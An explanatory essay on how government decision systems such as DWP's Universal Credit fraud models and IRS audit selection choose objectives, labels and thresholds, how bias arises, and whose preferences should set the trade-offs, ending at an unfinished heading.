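# Aligning government decision systems with human utility: whose preferences count and how bias is detected

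## What does it mean to align a government decision system with human utility?

A government decision system is the chain of data, models, rules and officials that produces a public decision about a person, such as whether to investigate a benefit claim, audit a tax return or refuse a grant. Many of these systems now rely on data analytics, a loose term for record matching, anomaly detection, scoring rules and predictive models that work on administrative records. Aligning such a system with human utility means choosing its goals well and then producing decisions that leave the people they affect better off by their own standards.

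Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, with higher numbers for the outcomes that person prefers. Officials rarely know how a decision will turn out, so they have to use expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A decision may also help one person and hurt another, so a government needs a rule, which economists call a welfare function, to combine their utilities into a single score.

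The United Kingdom's systems are unusually well documented, mostly because its public spending watchdog keeps reporting on them. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) puts the cost of fraud and error to the taxpayer at between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023-24, and describes 14 public-sector uses of analytics against it. The tax authority draws on more than 100 datasets to find people whose assets or lifestyle don't fit their declared income, and saves £3 billion to £4 billion a year. The transport department, by contrast, has a tool that spots the same photograph of an electric car charger in several grant claims, with savings under £100,000. Eleven of the 14 uses look for wrong payments after the money has gone out, two try to prevent them, and one does both. The examples came from finance directors on request, so they are a better guide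 to the range of uses than to how common each use is.

### One claim, from data to outcome

People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance to pay the bills until their first regular payment arrives. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a machine learning model on these requests. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. An algorithm learns from past claims which features tend to go with fraud, and the resulting model scores each new request for the probability of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who doesn't know whether the model or some other check flagged it. The caseworker looks at the evidence and either pays or refuses, and the outcome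 is added to the data from which the algorithm learns.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, here roughly "a caseworker found this request fraudulent". It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can observe directly, in this case what the claimant intended. (Proxy can also mean a feature that indirectly reveals which group someone belongs to, as a postcode might.) The objective is the quantity that the designers built the system to maximise or minimise. A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. British law lists nine, including age, race, sex and disability. Of these, the advances model uses only age.

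DWP runs a much larger operation, called Targeted Case Review, on claims already in payment. It selects most of the claims using fairly simple rules and some at random. The claimant has two weeks to send in evidence and may lose payments if it doesn't arrive. An agent then questions the claimant by telephone and, if they suspect fraud, passes the case to the counter-fraud team. The department told MPs, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, but that answer did not cover these reviews. A month later, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, with staff still making every decision. The distinction between a review and a fraud investigation matters to lawyers, but a claimant who has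 to find bank statements by a deadline is under investigation in the ordinary sense of the word.

Any such system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and statisticians lay these out in a grid, the confusion matrix:

| | The claim is incorrect | The claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags it | True positive: a check finds the error | False positive: a claimant who did nothing wrong goes through a check |
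| The system leaves it alone | False negative: the error carries on | True negative: nobody troubles the claimant |

DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives real figures for the top row. It records 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600 found something incorrect. That leaves 906,340 reviews of correct claims, or nearly four for every one that found an error.

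The bottom row is harder to fill in, because nobody checks the claims that the system leaves alone. The best available substitute is a random sample. In the latest one, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) found 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims incorrect, 21 of them overpaid. The reviews' hit rate, the share of flagged claims that prove incorrect, was 20% in 2024-25, while that year's random sample found 24%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that choosing claims at random would have found errors more often. DWP replies that the two exercises aren't comparable, because the sample counts almost any error above 10p while the reviews go after larger sums, and that its own equality analysis shows targeting finds more error by about 12 percentage points. That is a reasonable reply, but it also means that different parts of the department measure "incorrect" differently.

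### The threshold rule

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose that catching an incorrect claim is worth b, and that a wrongful investigation, meaning one into a claim that was correct all along, costs c. Measure both against leaving the claim alone, which counts as zero. If p is the probability that the claim is incorrect, flagging it brings b with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p. The expected utility of flagging is therefore

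pb − (1 − p)c

and flagging is the better choice when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) > c, so the rule is to flag when

p > c / (b + c)

If b is 300 and a wrongful investigation costs 100, the threshold is 100/400, or 0.25. If a wrongful investigation costs 900, the threshold is 900/1,200, or 0.75. At the lower cost, flagging a claim with a 40% chance of being incorrect has an expected value of 120 − 60 = 60, so an official should look into it. At the higher cost, the expected value is 120 − 540 = −420, so the official should leave it alone. The model, the data and the score are the same in both cases. The threshold depends on a judgement about how bad it is to put an honest person through an investigation, even though it looks like a technical setting and a data scientist may well be the person who enters it.

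The rule requires the score to be a real probability, so that about 40 in 100 claims scored 0.4 turn out to be incorrect. A score that merely ranks claims isn't enough. The rule must also account for staff time, which costs money whether or not the flag was right. If each check costs k, the threshold rises to (c + k)/(b + c).

Rough values for b are available. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's estimate that the advances model saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is at most about £700 per correct flag. DWP credits the case reviews with £1,168 million in past overpayments found and future ones prevented, or about £4,800 for each incorrect claim. The review programme cost around £358 million over the same period, or a little over £300 a review.

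As a rough calculation, subtracting the programme's cost from its savings leaves £810 million, or about £890 for each of the 906,340 reviews of correct claims. By the department's own accounting, the programme therefore has a net benefit as long as the average review of a correct claim does less than about £890 worth of harm.

This is a lenient test. It works with averages, while the threshold rule applies claim by claim, so a programme that passes on average can still contain many reviews that weren't worth doing. It also counts every pound the Treasury keeps as a pound of benefit to society, even though a claimant has lost that pound. When DWP assessed new powers to recover debts, it instead treated the gain to the public purse and the loss to the debtor as cancelling out. If the same approach is used here, b shrinks to the value people place on the money going where Parliament intended,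 on deterrence, and on stopping debts from building up. Those may be worth a lot, but we can't assume they are worth £4,800.

There seems to be no good estimate of c. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review, and raised serious questions about whether the process can stay fair as it grows. Such interviews can reveal a burden on claimants but can't measure its size. In its advice on getting the most out of risk scoring, the National Audit Office tells departments to reduce false positives because staff would then have fewer correct cases to review. That reasoning accounts for k but leaves out the burden on claimants.

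### Three things called bias

People who call a decision system biased may mean any of three faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

They may mean systematic error in measurement, where the records are wrong in a consistent direction. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives a current example. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit properly, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, although its own records already show what other benefits the person receives. The auditors have objected since 2018-19 that these are official errors. Overpayments from failing to take other benefits into account came to £62 million across the benefits DWP measured in 2025-26. The sum is small by the department's standards, but a model trained on such labels would learn to treat the department's errors as claimants' errors.

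People who call a decision system biased may mean that it treats groups unequally or that its results are unequal. DWP's own analysis for 2024-25 found that the advances model sent requests from non-UK nationals and from claimants aged 45 and over for review more often than those groups' rates of confirmed fraud warranted. Claimants whose legitimate requests were reviewed still got their money, but they had to find extra evidence and typically waited an extra day. Whether a gap like this is unfair depends partly on how fairness is measured, and different measures can give different answers.

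Or they may mean that the system has the wrong goal. In 2025-26 claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes, for instance by not reporting a change that would have raised their payments. DWP leaves this sum out of its fraud and error statistics and publishes it separately, because claimants have no legal right to the higher amount until they report the change. But the legal category makes no difference to how short of money a claimant is, and the sum is nearly twice what the department overpaid through honest claimant error. A model designed only to cut overpayments could have perfect labels and treat every group alike, and still do nothing for these people.

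### The value alignment problem

This last fault resembles the value alignment problem described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Russell, most AI research has followed a standard model in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. But the objective rarely includes everything people care about, and a capable optimiser will often push whatever is left out to extremes because nothing in the objective constrains it.

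The threshold rule is a simple example of this problem. If the objective omits the harm to honest claimants, c is zero, so the threshold c/(b + c) is also zero and every claim with any chance of an error becomes worth investigating. Only the wage bill then limits the number of investigations. This can happen with a spreadsheet as well as with an advanced AI.

Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and learn more about it from what people do. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning, without coming to want coffee itself. This approach does not require a universal moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to a critic that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single set of human values to put into the machine.

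That answers the critic but leaves most of a government's problem unsolved. The robot has only one owner to watch, while a benefits office has claimants, taxpayers and ministers, who want different things and can't all have them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI & Government* describes the difficulty as how societies agree on the objective function in the first place, since economic and social aims conflict and people rank them according to their politics.

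Suppose they did agree, and a department built a model that met the objective perfectly. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, argue that this still wouldn't be enough, because a sound component can sit inside an unsound system. They want auditors to map and judge the entire chain of decisions. One of their examples is a tool that flags high-risk cases for child welfare workers. It was more accurate than the practice it replaced, but the workers overrode it more often than was justified, for reasons still under study at the time. Another example comes from simulations of predictive policing, in which an algorithm that looks fair learns from discovered crime. Police find more crime where the algorithm sends them, and it uses the new records to send them back.

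The evidence here is thin, with only one deployment and some simulations. Osoba and colleagues also admit that research programmes like theirs often slip back into using the map to choose single algorithms to audit. The argument doesn't need much evidence, though. The advances model also uses the outcomes of its own referrals, so the same kind of loop is at least possible there. DWP's safeguards are outside the model. The department mixes in a control group of requests and hides the scores from caseworkers.

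The rest of the chain also changes the numbers that go into the threshold. The value of c is lower for a one-day delay to an advance than for two weeks of gathering documents followed by a suspended payment. A department that made its reviews shorter and gentler could therefore justify flagging more claims without changing the model.

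## What do public algorithms maximise in practice?

The label a decision system is trained to predict determines which people officials investigate or help, while the threshold determines how many. A model's score for a person is its best estimate of the label (Y) given that person's records (x), written E[Y | x]. An office that picks the 1,000 people with the highest scores is therefore maximising the expected total of the label among the people it picks, and nothing else about them. A system trained on cost selects people with high costs, and one trained on "a caseworker found fraud" selects the people caseworkers tend to catch, whatever the office calls the score.

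If the label differs from the real goal for some group of people, better data and a better model won't fix the problem. They only bring the score closer to the label, so they reproduce the difference more accurately. Choosing the label is therefore a policy decision, though the people who make it often don't realise this.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known example comes from American hospitals, many of which use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool at a large teaching hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the tool predicted their medical costs, which are higher for sicker people. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less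 than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The tool did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses the patients actually had, which can't be known in advance. When the researchers trained new models that differed only in the label, the Black share of the top 3% nearly doubled, from 14.1% for a model of cost to 26.7% for a model of chronic conditions. This second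 comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the label alone.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024, a federal rule required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule also includes a general ban on discrimination through decision tools. But the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, and the bias in this case came from the label.

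### Wrongly claimed credits or unpaid tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice when it decides whose tax returns to audit. People can underpay by misreporting their income or by claiming a credit they aren't entitled to. The biggest credit for workers on low and middle incomes is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). If it exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. Most of its value depends on having children at home, so a typical error is to claim a child who lived elsewhere for most of the year.

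Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million returns for the tax year 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and checked the estimates against voter records from North Carolina. From these probabilities, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. At the low end, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of the rest.

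In the study's main breakdown, about 70% of the gap comes from unequal audit rates among people who all claim the EITC, though other accounting methods put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits its claimants heavily. The study's figures, as reported in ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, show that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits.

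To find out why, the researchers needed to know what the IRS would have found if it had chosen other returns. The IRS also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line for research. Using nearly 72,000 of these audits, the researchers could select returns by different rules and look up the true results. They tried two objectives: finding the most money lost through wrongly claimed credits, and finding the most underreported tax from any source. For each, they simulated one selector that knew the true results and a realistic one that had to predict them. Every row below uses the same audit rate for EITC claimants, about 1.45%.

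| How the IRS chooses among EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reverses the gap because different people make different mistakes. Among the returns with the largest credit overclaims, 80% had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant. Among those with the most unpaid tax overall, 86% had underreported business income, often by so much that fairly well-off people seemed to qualify for the credit. About 27% of Black claimants made errors about dependants, against 16% of others, but Black claimants were less common among those who underreported the most business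 income. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that the law partly explains the errors about dependants. It can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even when they help to support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to marry.

The label doesn't fully explain the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. Perfect targeting of credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was nearly 2. The rest seems to come at least partly from prediction errors that differ between the groups. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check family ties lack the father's identity more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

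The details of the IRS's selection process are confidential, so the researchers built their own simulations. The one that targets credit overclaims closely matches actual practice, while the one that targets total tax is far from it. Government documents also describe the main EITC selection program as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. The evidence that the objective matters is therefore strong, though exactly how much of the problem it explains is uncertain.

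The IRS could have reasons for its choice. Around a quarter of EITC spending is paid improperly, and some people think that paying money to the wrong person is worse than failing to collect the same sum. That is a value judgement that a model can't make. Elzayn and colleagues trace the heavy auditing of EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to save the credit's funding from House Republicans. They add that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritise credit overclaims over other unpaid tax. An advisory subcommittee likewise concluded, in the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms.

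### The chance of an error or the size of it

A tax agency that has decided to pursue all unpaid tax must still choose between predicting whether a return is wrong and predicting by how much. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using the same random audits. The paper focuses on vertical equity, the idea that a tax system should treat people with different incomes in appropriately different ways. In the audit data, both the rate and the size of underreporting rose with income, yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than almost any other group.

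The team simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores:

| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | Audits that find nothing | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model, like those the IRS has used | Chance of an error above $200 | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest, a more flexible model | Chance of an error above $200 | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
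| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The more flexible model was far better at its assigned task but found half as much tax. It selected low and middle earners, whose errors are easy to predict, and did not select the top fifth of incomes. Predicting the size of the error instead moved audits up the income scale and more than tripled the tax found. The study also tested standard fairness techniques, which force a model to treat income groups alike in some respect. The strictest of these cut the tax found to $0.5 billion and still under-audited the rich. In this case, at least, changing what the model predicted worked much better than adding fairness constraints to the original model.

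In the last row, nearly one audit in four falls on someone who had paid the right amount or close to it. On the study's figure of 1,125,000 audits a year, that is about 262,000 people, compared with 39,000 under the flexible model that predicts the chance of an error. The extra revenue, net of staff costs, comes to about $30,000 for each additional compliant taxpayer audited. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but someone should be asked to, and neither label accounts for the burden on compliant taxpayers.

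The cost of staff time can undo the whole improvement. An EITC audit by post costs the IRS about $23, according to Elzayn and colleagues, while one involving substantial business income costs about $370. They calculate that auditing the same number of claimants for total tax would bring in more than enough to cover the extra cost. But agencies usually work within a fixed budget rather than a fixed number of audits. Black and colleagues simulated an IRS with $125 million to spend on finding as much tax as possible. The best plan was to rank returns by money found per dollar spent, and nearly all the audits fell on people with lower incomes. In the simulation, this plan found $21 billion, twice as much as the best model in the table, at a quarter of the cost.

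That figure is probably too high, since it is calculated as if each cheap postal audit would find everything that a line-by-line examination found. Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite research in which the IRS found against the taxpayer in up to 75% of postal EITC audits because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or inadequate. The calculation also leaves out the burden on the taxpayer. About two-thirds of EITC audits happen before the refund is paid, so a family may wait months for money it needs for rent.

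### What the IRS changed

The IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that its own work with the Treasury had confirmed the general results, and it promised far fewer postal audits of tax credits. It had also adjusted how its risk scores use information about where children live, and it planned to test two alternative ways of choosing EITC cases.

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, records a fall in new EITC audits from 183,607 to 86,521 in a year. One of the trial models targets business expenses on returns that claim credits, which is close to what Elzayn and colleagues recommended. But the IRS had set no goal for reducing the racial gap, so it could not tell whether it had succeeded. Managers told the inspectors that people with similar levels of noncompliance should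 face a similar risk of audit. This seemingly neutral standard doesn't specify whether noncompliance means wrongly claimed credits or unpaid tax, and the table of audit rates shows how much that choice matters.

The IRS's measure of its own success had a similar fault. The agency tracks the share of audits that lead to no change in the tax due, and aims to keep it low. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the IRS counts an audit as a "change" when the taxpayer never replies. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Since the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could increasingly audit people who don't answer letters and record this as growing accuracy. GAO made six recommendations, including a version of the measure that excludes these cases. The IRS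 agreed to all six, and all were still open when it last reported progress, in January 2025. In a separate review of the agency's AI, GAO found no process for ensuring that its investments serve agency-wide goals.

Since then the IRS has lost much of the staff it would need for harder audits. Its auditing and collections workforce had shrunk by almost 10,000, to 17,517, by January 2026, and audit revenue fell by 35% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. A total-tax objective calls for audits of business income, but the division for small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening new audits from March 2025 until the end of that fiscal year (Taxgirl, 2026). Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, still found audits concentrated at the two ends of the income scale. These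 sources don't show what has happened to the racial gap, but a smaller budget favours the cheap audits that helped to create it.

### The neediest or those who would gain most

A department whose label measures need well may still be maximising the wrong thing, because the people in the worst position are not always the ones whom help would benefit most. The sickest patients may include some whom extra nursing can't help. In anti-poverty programmes, one family may spend a grant on food within weeks, while another uses a grant of the same size to start a business that raises its income for years.

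In *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) compared giving aid to the poorest households with giving it to those that would gain most. They used a randomised trial of large cash grants from a charity to poor households in rural Kenya. Random assignment let them train models to predict both how poor a household would be without a grant and how much a grant would improve its position. The two rankings conflicted. Choosing households by poverty alone was a bad policy by the usual standards of welfare economics, unless the decision-maker cared about redistribution to an extreme degree.

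Whether a welfare function favours a poorer household or one that would gain more from a grant depends on how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. For example, household A lives on £100 a month and a grant would add £10, while household B lives on £200 and the same grant would add £40. Ranking by need favours A, and ranking by gain favours B. Economists often take utility to be the logarithm of consumption. A's utility then rises by ln(110/100), or about 0.10, and B's by ln(240/200), or about 0.18, so B should get the grant. If utility is instead −1/consumption, which favours the poor more strongly, A's rises by 0.00091 and B's by 0.00083, so A should get it.

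This is a stronger argument for making the choice openly than for always targeting gain. Predicting gains takes a randomised trial or something close to it, which few departments have, while they can often estimate need from a survey. The Kenyan result comes from one programme in one region, and gains that arrive within a few years may not last. Some people also believe that the worst off have a moral claim to help even if others would gain more from it, and many voters will find it perverse to pass over the destitute because they would only spend the money on food.

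### Reading values off an existing programme

An office's decisions reflect values even if it has never written them down. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight try to infer those values from a programme's choices. They study PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families cash if their children went to school and the family attended health clinics. Because the programme began with a randomised trial, the researchers could estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption, schooling and health.

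The method assumes that a programme ranks households by

priority = welfare weight × estimated gain

where the gain adds up the different outcomes, each multiplied by the value the programme seems to put on it. The ranking is known and the trial supplies the gains, so the researchers can solve for the weights that fit best. If two households have equal priority but one would gain 60 and the other 40, the programme must be counting each unit of the first household's gain only two-thirds as much.

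PROGRESA gave indigenous households priority, but the implied welfare weight on them was lower than on other households. Indigenous households gained more from the programme, and their priority was smaller than those gains alone would justify. Looking only at who received priority would wrongly suggest that the programme placed more weight on their welfare.

The calculation can't establish that Mexico's government cared less about indigenous families. It recovers officials' values only if they knew what each household would gain, and the officials who designed PROGRESA ranked households by poverty before the trial had produced any such estimates. A low weight may only mean that they didn't know how much indigenous families would benefit.

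The same method would go wrong in the same way if applied to the American cases. It would suggest that the hospital cared less about illness in Black patients, when someone had just picked a convenient label. For the IRS, the inferred weights would partly reflect a deliberate choice, the political deal of 1997, and partly neglect. GAO found that some of the agency's risk scores differ by sex and that nobody had updated them since 2001. A department that copied its inferred weights into a new system would be making unintended priorities official. The weights are more useful for questioning the people in charge. If officials are shown that their programme gives one group's gains two-thirds the weight of another's, they can defend the figure or change it, and the public can be asked for its own view.

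### How the queue divides the money

A score still has to become an allocation, and the rule that does this has its own effect on who gets what. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules in a simple mathematical model. A city has B places to give to N people, who fall into categories such as families and single adults. Under the hierarchical rule, the city serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and draws lots in the category where places run out. Under the weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the places. (These weights are shares of a budget and not the welfare weights above.)

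Moon and Guha then look at groups that cut across the categories, such as refugees and non-refugees, and compare each group's chance of a place. They measure the gap as both a difference and a ratio, which can diverge widely when places are scarce. If one group has a 40% chance and the other 1%, the difference is 39 percentage points and the ratio is 40 to 1. Adding one point to each leaves the difference the same but lowers the ratio to about 20 to 1. An official who tracks only the difference would miss this large change in the second group's relative position. Moon and Guha conclude that the ratio can grow without limit under the hierarchical rule as resources shrink, and that the weighted rule avoids this.

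A worked example uses shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely to be in families. If there were places for 5% of the shelter population (468 people) and families had priority, 5.5% of refugees would get a place, compared with 4.4% of non-refugees, a relative advantage of 26%. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%.

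The result is narrower than it sounds. While the places all go to the top category, a group's chance is

B × (share of the group in the top category) / (size of the top category)

so when one group's chance is divided by another's, B cancels. Making places scarcer within the top category leaves the ratio exactly where it was. The ratio becomes huge only if one group hardly appears in the categories that get served, so it is the make-up of those categories, together with scarcity, that does the damage.

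The model also assumes that everyone in a category has the same chance, with no discrimination inside it, and that the weights never change. If a category's share exceeds the number of people in it, the spare places go unused. Moon and Guha chose these simplifications to isolate the effect of the rule, and they acknowledge that many real systems would reassign the spare places. They also suggest that people in the queue experience the ratio more than the difference, which is plausible but can't be tested with shelter counts.

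The model includes no measure of need or benefit. In the shelter example, the weighted rule halves the refugees' relative advantage by moving about 140 of the 468 places from people in families to single adults. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a month without housing is for a child than for a single adult, and on whose opinion of that should count.

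## Whose preferences should count?

A housing office that reserves places for families has put a value on a child's month without shelter, and that value has to come from somebody. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) splits the problem into three decisions, which are standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those people think), and aggregation (how to combine their views). The paper is about AI in general, but elections and markets involve the same decisions. Somebody has to make them before the process starts, because a vote can't decide who gets to take part in it. For example, American women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

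The choice of whose preferences count can change a decision even when nobody disputes the facts. With a correct flag worth 300, the threshold for investigating a claim was 0.25 when the harm of a wrongful investigation was set at 100, and 0.75 when it was set at 900. Suppose that people who never claim benefits put the harm at 100 and claimants put it at 900. If everyone counts equally and a fifth of the public claims benefits, the average harm is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260, and the threshold is 260/(300 + 260), or about 0.46. A claim with a 50% chance of being incorrect would then be investigated, but it would not be if only claimants' preferences counted.

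How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from how the researchers measured the preference.

### The candidates

The legislature has the strongest formal claim because its members answer to voters and a later legislature can reverse an earlier one's decisions. An official who departs from a statute because experts or claimants prefer something else is replacing a public decision with a private one. But statutes mostly set out who is entitled to what. They seldom specify how many honest people an agency may investigate for each dishonest one it finds. Congress, for example, left the IRS free to choose between pursuing overclaimed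 credits and unpaid tax.

Asking voters directly could fill that gap. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a system's designer has no right to a bigger say than anyone else. But most voters will never go through a benefit review, so the majority can set harsh terms at little risk to itself.

The people subject to the decision do bear that risk, and they know things others don't, such as how hard it is to find old bank statements in two weeks. But they bear only a small part of the cost of wrong payments, and some of them are the people the checks are meant to catch. Giving claimants a veto would probably lead to too few checks.

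The money belongs to taxpayers, but claimants pay taxes too, and it isn't obvious that someone who pays more tax should have more say. Baum (2024) observes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that markets give richer people more weight, while elections give everyone one vote. "What society wants" therefore depends on which of these models a department copies.

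Officials know what a caseworker can check in an hour and which rules confuse honest people. But they also have targets of their own, so letting them choose the objective is risky. The IRS, for example, counts an unanswered letter as a successful audit. Experts can estimate how likely an error is and what effect a threshold will have, but their training gives them no special authority on how bad it is to investigate an honest person.

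The case for counting people who can't vote is that a decision can hurt them as much as anyone, while politicians have little reason to notice. Non-UK nationals, many of whom can't vote in British general elections, were among the groups that DWP's advances model sent for review too often. Children can't vote either. Baum thinks that leaving them out may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, but a parent who misses a deadline can lose money that the child lives on. Future people are even harder to include because nobody can survey them, so someone must speak on their behalf. They may also vastly outnumber the living, in which case counting each of them equally would let whoever represents them outvote everyone alive.

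These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the threshold has several parts. Experts are best placed to estimate p, the probability of an error, and officials to estimate k, the cost of a check. The legislature, on behalf of voters and taxpayers, has the best claim to set b, the value of stopping a wrong payment. The people who go through investigations know most about c. It is hard to put b and c on the same scale, because claimants have a reason to overstate c and a finance ministry has a reason to overstate b.

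### What claimants and non-claimants would accept

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) provide evidence on whether it matters in practice who supplies these judgements. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, they asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how they would weigh faster benefit decisions against more mistakes.

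The first US survey, in February 2022, had 987 respondents who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. A fifth of them were claiming benefits. Each compared an official who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with 36 hypothetical AI programs that would decide it one to six weeks sooner but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Respondents marked their preference from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the program). The UK survey followed in September, with 1,462 respondents, about half of them on Universal Credit. It covered 20 programs that would cut up to three weeks from a four-week wait but make up to 20% more false rejections.

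The researchers randomly assigned some respondents to answer from their own position and others to answer from the other group's position. In the UK, they paid the second set 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's actual average.

| | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false rejections accepted for a decision one week sooner | 2.4% | 5% |
| How much less willing claimants were to use the program | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
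| Non-claimants' error when answering as claimants | 6.4 points too willing | 4.2 points too willing |
| Claimants' error when answering as non-claimants | 4.8 points too unwilling | 0.9 points too unwilling (not statistically significant) |

In all 56 scenarios, claimants were on average less willing than non-claimants to use the program. In the US, non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants missed by slightly more than the whole gap between the groups, so their own opinions would have been about as good a guide to what claimants thought. In the UK, where participants could earn up to 60p for accuracy, trying to answer as claimants closed only about a quarter of the gap. A bigger reward might have produced more effort, but Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants were more accurate if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon.

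The two groups answered slightly different questions. Claimants answering for themselves imagined their own application, while non-claimants judged someone else's. This difference could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the non-claimants who imagined their own application still gave higher answers than claimants.

A third study, in December 2024, asked people to choose between AI programs rather than between a person and a machine. Its 800 American respondents, half of them claimants, saw 30 pairs of programs and picked one from each pair. For each 1% cut in waiting time, non-claimants would accept a 0.3% rise in false rejections and claimants a 0.2% rise. The main difference was that claimants put only about half as much weight on speed as non-claimants did. They also put slightly less weight on accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about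 other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

This study also weakens the claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Non-claimants overestimated how much speed matters to claimants by 8.2 points, and claimants underestimated how much accuracy matters to non-claimants by 8.0 points. The asymmetry is clear in the UK survey and less so in the other two.

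Some respondents in the UK survey were also told that claimants could appeal to a human official. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on the trade-offs they would accept, and the estimate is consistent with only a small effect. (A Max Planck Society press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust, which is more than the paper reports.) Perhaps people reason that even claimants who win an appeal may struggle to pay the rent while they wait. Whatever the explanation, a department can't assume that adding an appeal will make a less accurate system acceptable.

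### Calibrating a system to average opinion

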